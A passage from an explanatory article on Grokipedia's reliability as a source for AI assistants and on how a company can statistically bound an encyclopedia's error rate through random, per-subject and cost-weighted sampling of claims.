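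Past entries in the log had also changed. A mass rewrite in March apparently removed the passages that earlier suggestions referred to, and the software relabeled many approved suggestions as rejected. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, an outside archive lists ten approved edits from the launch week. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although their content appears to be in the article. The researchers could discover this only because journalists at Columbia's Tow Center had kept a copy of the log. Wikipedia's history, by contrast, stores the text of each version, so readers can see what changed without relying on a label.

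Errors in Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* in which an earlier OpenAI model cited Grokipedia on topics such as an Iranian telecommunications company and a historian who had testified as an expert witness. The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports that Perplexity, Microsoft's assistant, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews also cite it. In March 2026, the marketing company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia, or about one for every 70. The count doesn't show how many of those answers repeated an error, but the *Guardian*'s examples suggest that assistants cite Grokipedia on narrow questions, where fewer other pages could correct it.

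### What 300 correct claims prove

A company that wants to rely on an encyclopedia can measure the error rate itself. It first has to define a claim as a single statement that evidence could show to be false. "The designer opened a workshop in Leeds in 1962" contains at least two claims, the place and the year, but "The designer was influential" contains none that a checker could settle. The definition affects the measured error rate because, if only the year is wrong, counting by sentence marks the whole first example as wrong, while counting by claim marks only the year.

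The next step is to draw claims at random, giving each the same chance. Picking a random article and then one claim from it doesn't do this, since a claim in an article with ten claims would be ten times as likely to come up as one in an article with a hundred. For an AI system, it makes more sense to draw from the claims its agents retrieved, for instance over the past three months, because that measures the accuracy of the part of the encyclopedia they use. People then check each claim against evidence from outside the encyclopedia, such as an official register, and count the errors.

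Suppose they check 300 claims and find no errors. The error rate needn't be zero, because a few errors could have escaped the sample. If a share *p* of all claims is false, the chance that 300 random ones are all correct is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. At 2%, it is only 0.2%. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

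The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 claims would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. For any error-free sample, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 claims without an error, so verifying Musk's "several orders of magnitude" would take much more checking.

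The calculation assumes that the checkers recognize every false claim. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample shows only that the rate of detectable errors is below 1%, and the bound on all errors is 1% / 0.8, or 1.25%. The company can estimate the share they catch by planting known errors in the sample. But planted errors don't measure how often the checkers rely on the encyclopedia's own sources. Someone who looked up the Brazilian aardvark in the *Telegraph* would have marked it correct. If half of all false claims have spread to the sources the checkers use, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

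### What an average can hide

A low average error rate is weak evidence that a source is accurate on a rare subject. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million claims, and the only false ones are its 1,000 claims about furniture safety. Its overall error rate is only 0.1%, and a random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of including none about furniture safety. The company would correctly conclude that the encyclopedia is more than 99% accurate, but its agent would still get every furniture safety question wrong.

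Deliberate errors are even harder to find by random sampling. Figures from Semnani and colleagues imply that the English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. If someone changes one of them, a random sample of 300 has about a 1 in 8 million chance of including it. The change barely affects the error rate, but everyone who asks about that fact may get the false answer. An attacker also chooses the page for its effect, but the error rate counts an error planted to do harm the same as one nobody will notice.

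Sampling claims from the encyclopedia can't find missing information either. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, from 2014, compared German Wikipedia articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. The information was 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. An agent that finds no warning about a drug in an article can't conclude that the drug is safe. To measure omissions, checkers have to sample items from the textbook and look up each one in the encyclopedia.

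All these results also go out of date. Wikipedia's text changes every minute, so an error rate describes only the version that the checkers saw. A company could keep serving that version to its agents, but its facts would become outdated, as Grokipedia's did between April and September. Grokipedia itself has also changed since it was first studied. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all earlier studies tested version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2. One remedy is to check 25 claims every week, so that the company always has a sample of 300 from the past 12 weeks. A sudden run of errors would be a reason to investigate.

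### Choosing which claims to check

Sampling each subject separately keeps a good average from hiding a bad subject. The drug comparison sampled one subject, so its 99.7% applies only to drugs. Separate samples require checking more claims, because each subject needs as many as the whole encyclopedia did for an equally tight bound on the error rate. If 60 claims from a subject contain no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is still about 5%, which may be low enough for the history of chair design but not for fire safety.

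The company can save effort by also considering what an error would cost. Suppose the furniture retailer's agents take 10,000 claims a year from an encyclopedia. Of these, 9,900 are about designers and styles, and a mistake costs $5 to correct on a product page. The other 100 are about whether the law restricts trade in a particular timber, and a mistake could cost $10,000 in seized goods.

A random sample of 300 would include about three of the timber claims. Even if all 300 were correct, nearly 100 of the 10,000 claims could still be false. Those could be the timber claims, in which case the loss could approach $1 million. With the same number of checks, the retailer could verify all 100 timber claims against the official list of protected species and sample 200 of the others. If those 200 were correct, the error rate among the non-timber claims would be below about 1.5%, which limits the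 loss to roughly $740 a year.

This also offers some protection against a targeted page, as long as the agent checks the official list at the time of each order. A check from last spring wouldn't help if someone edited the timber's article yesterday.
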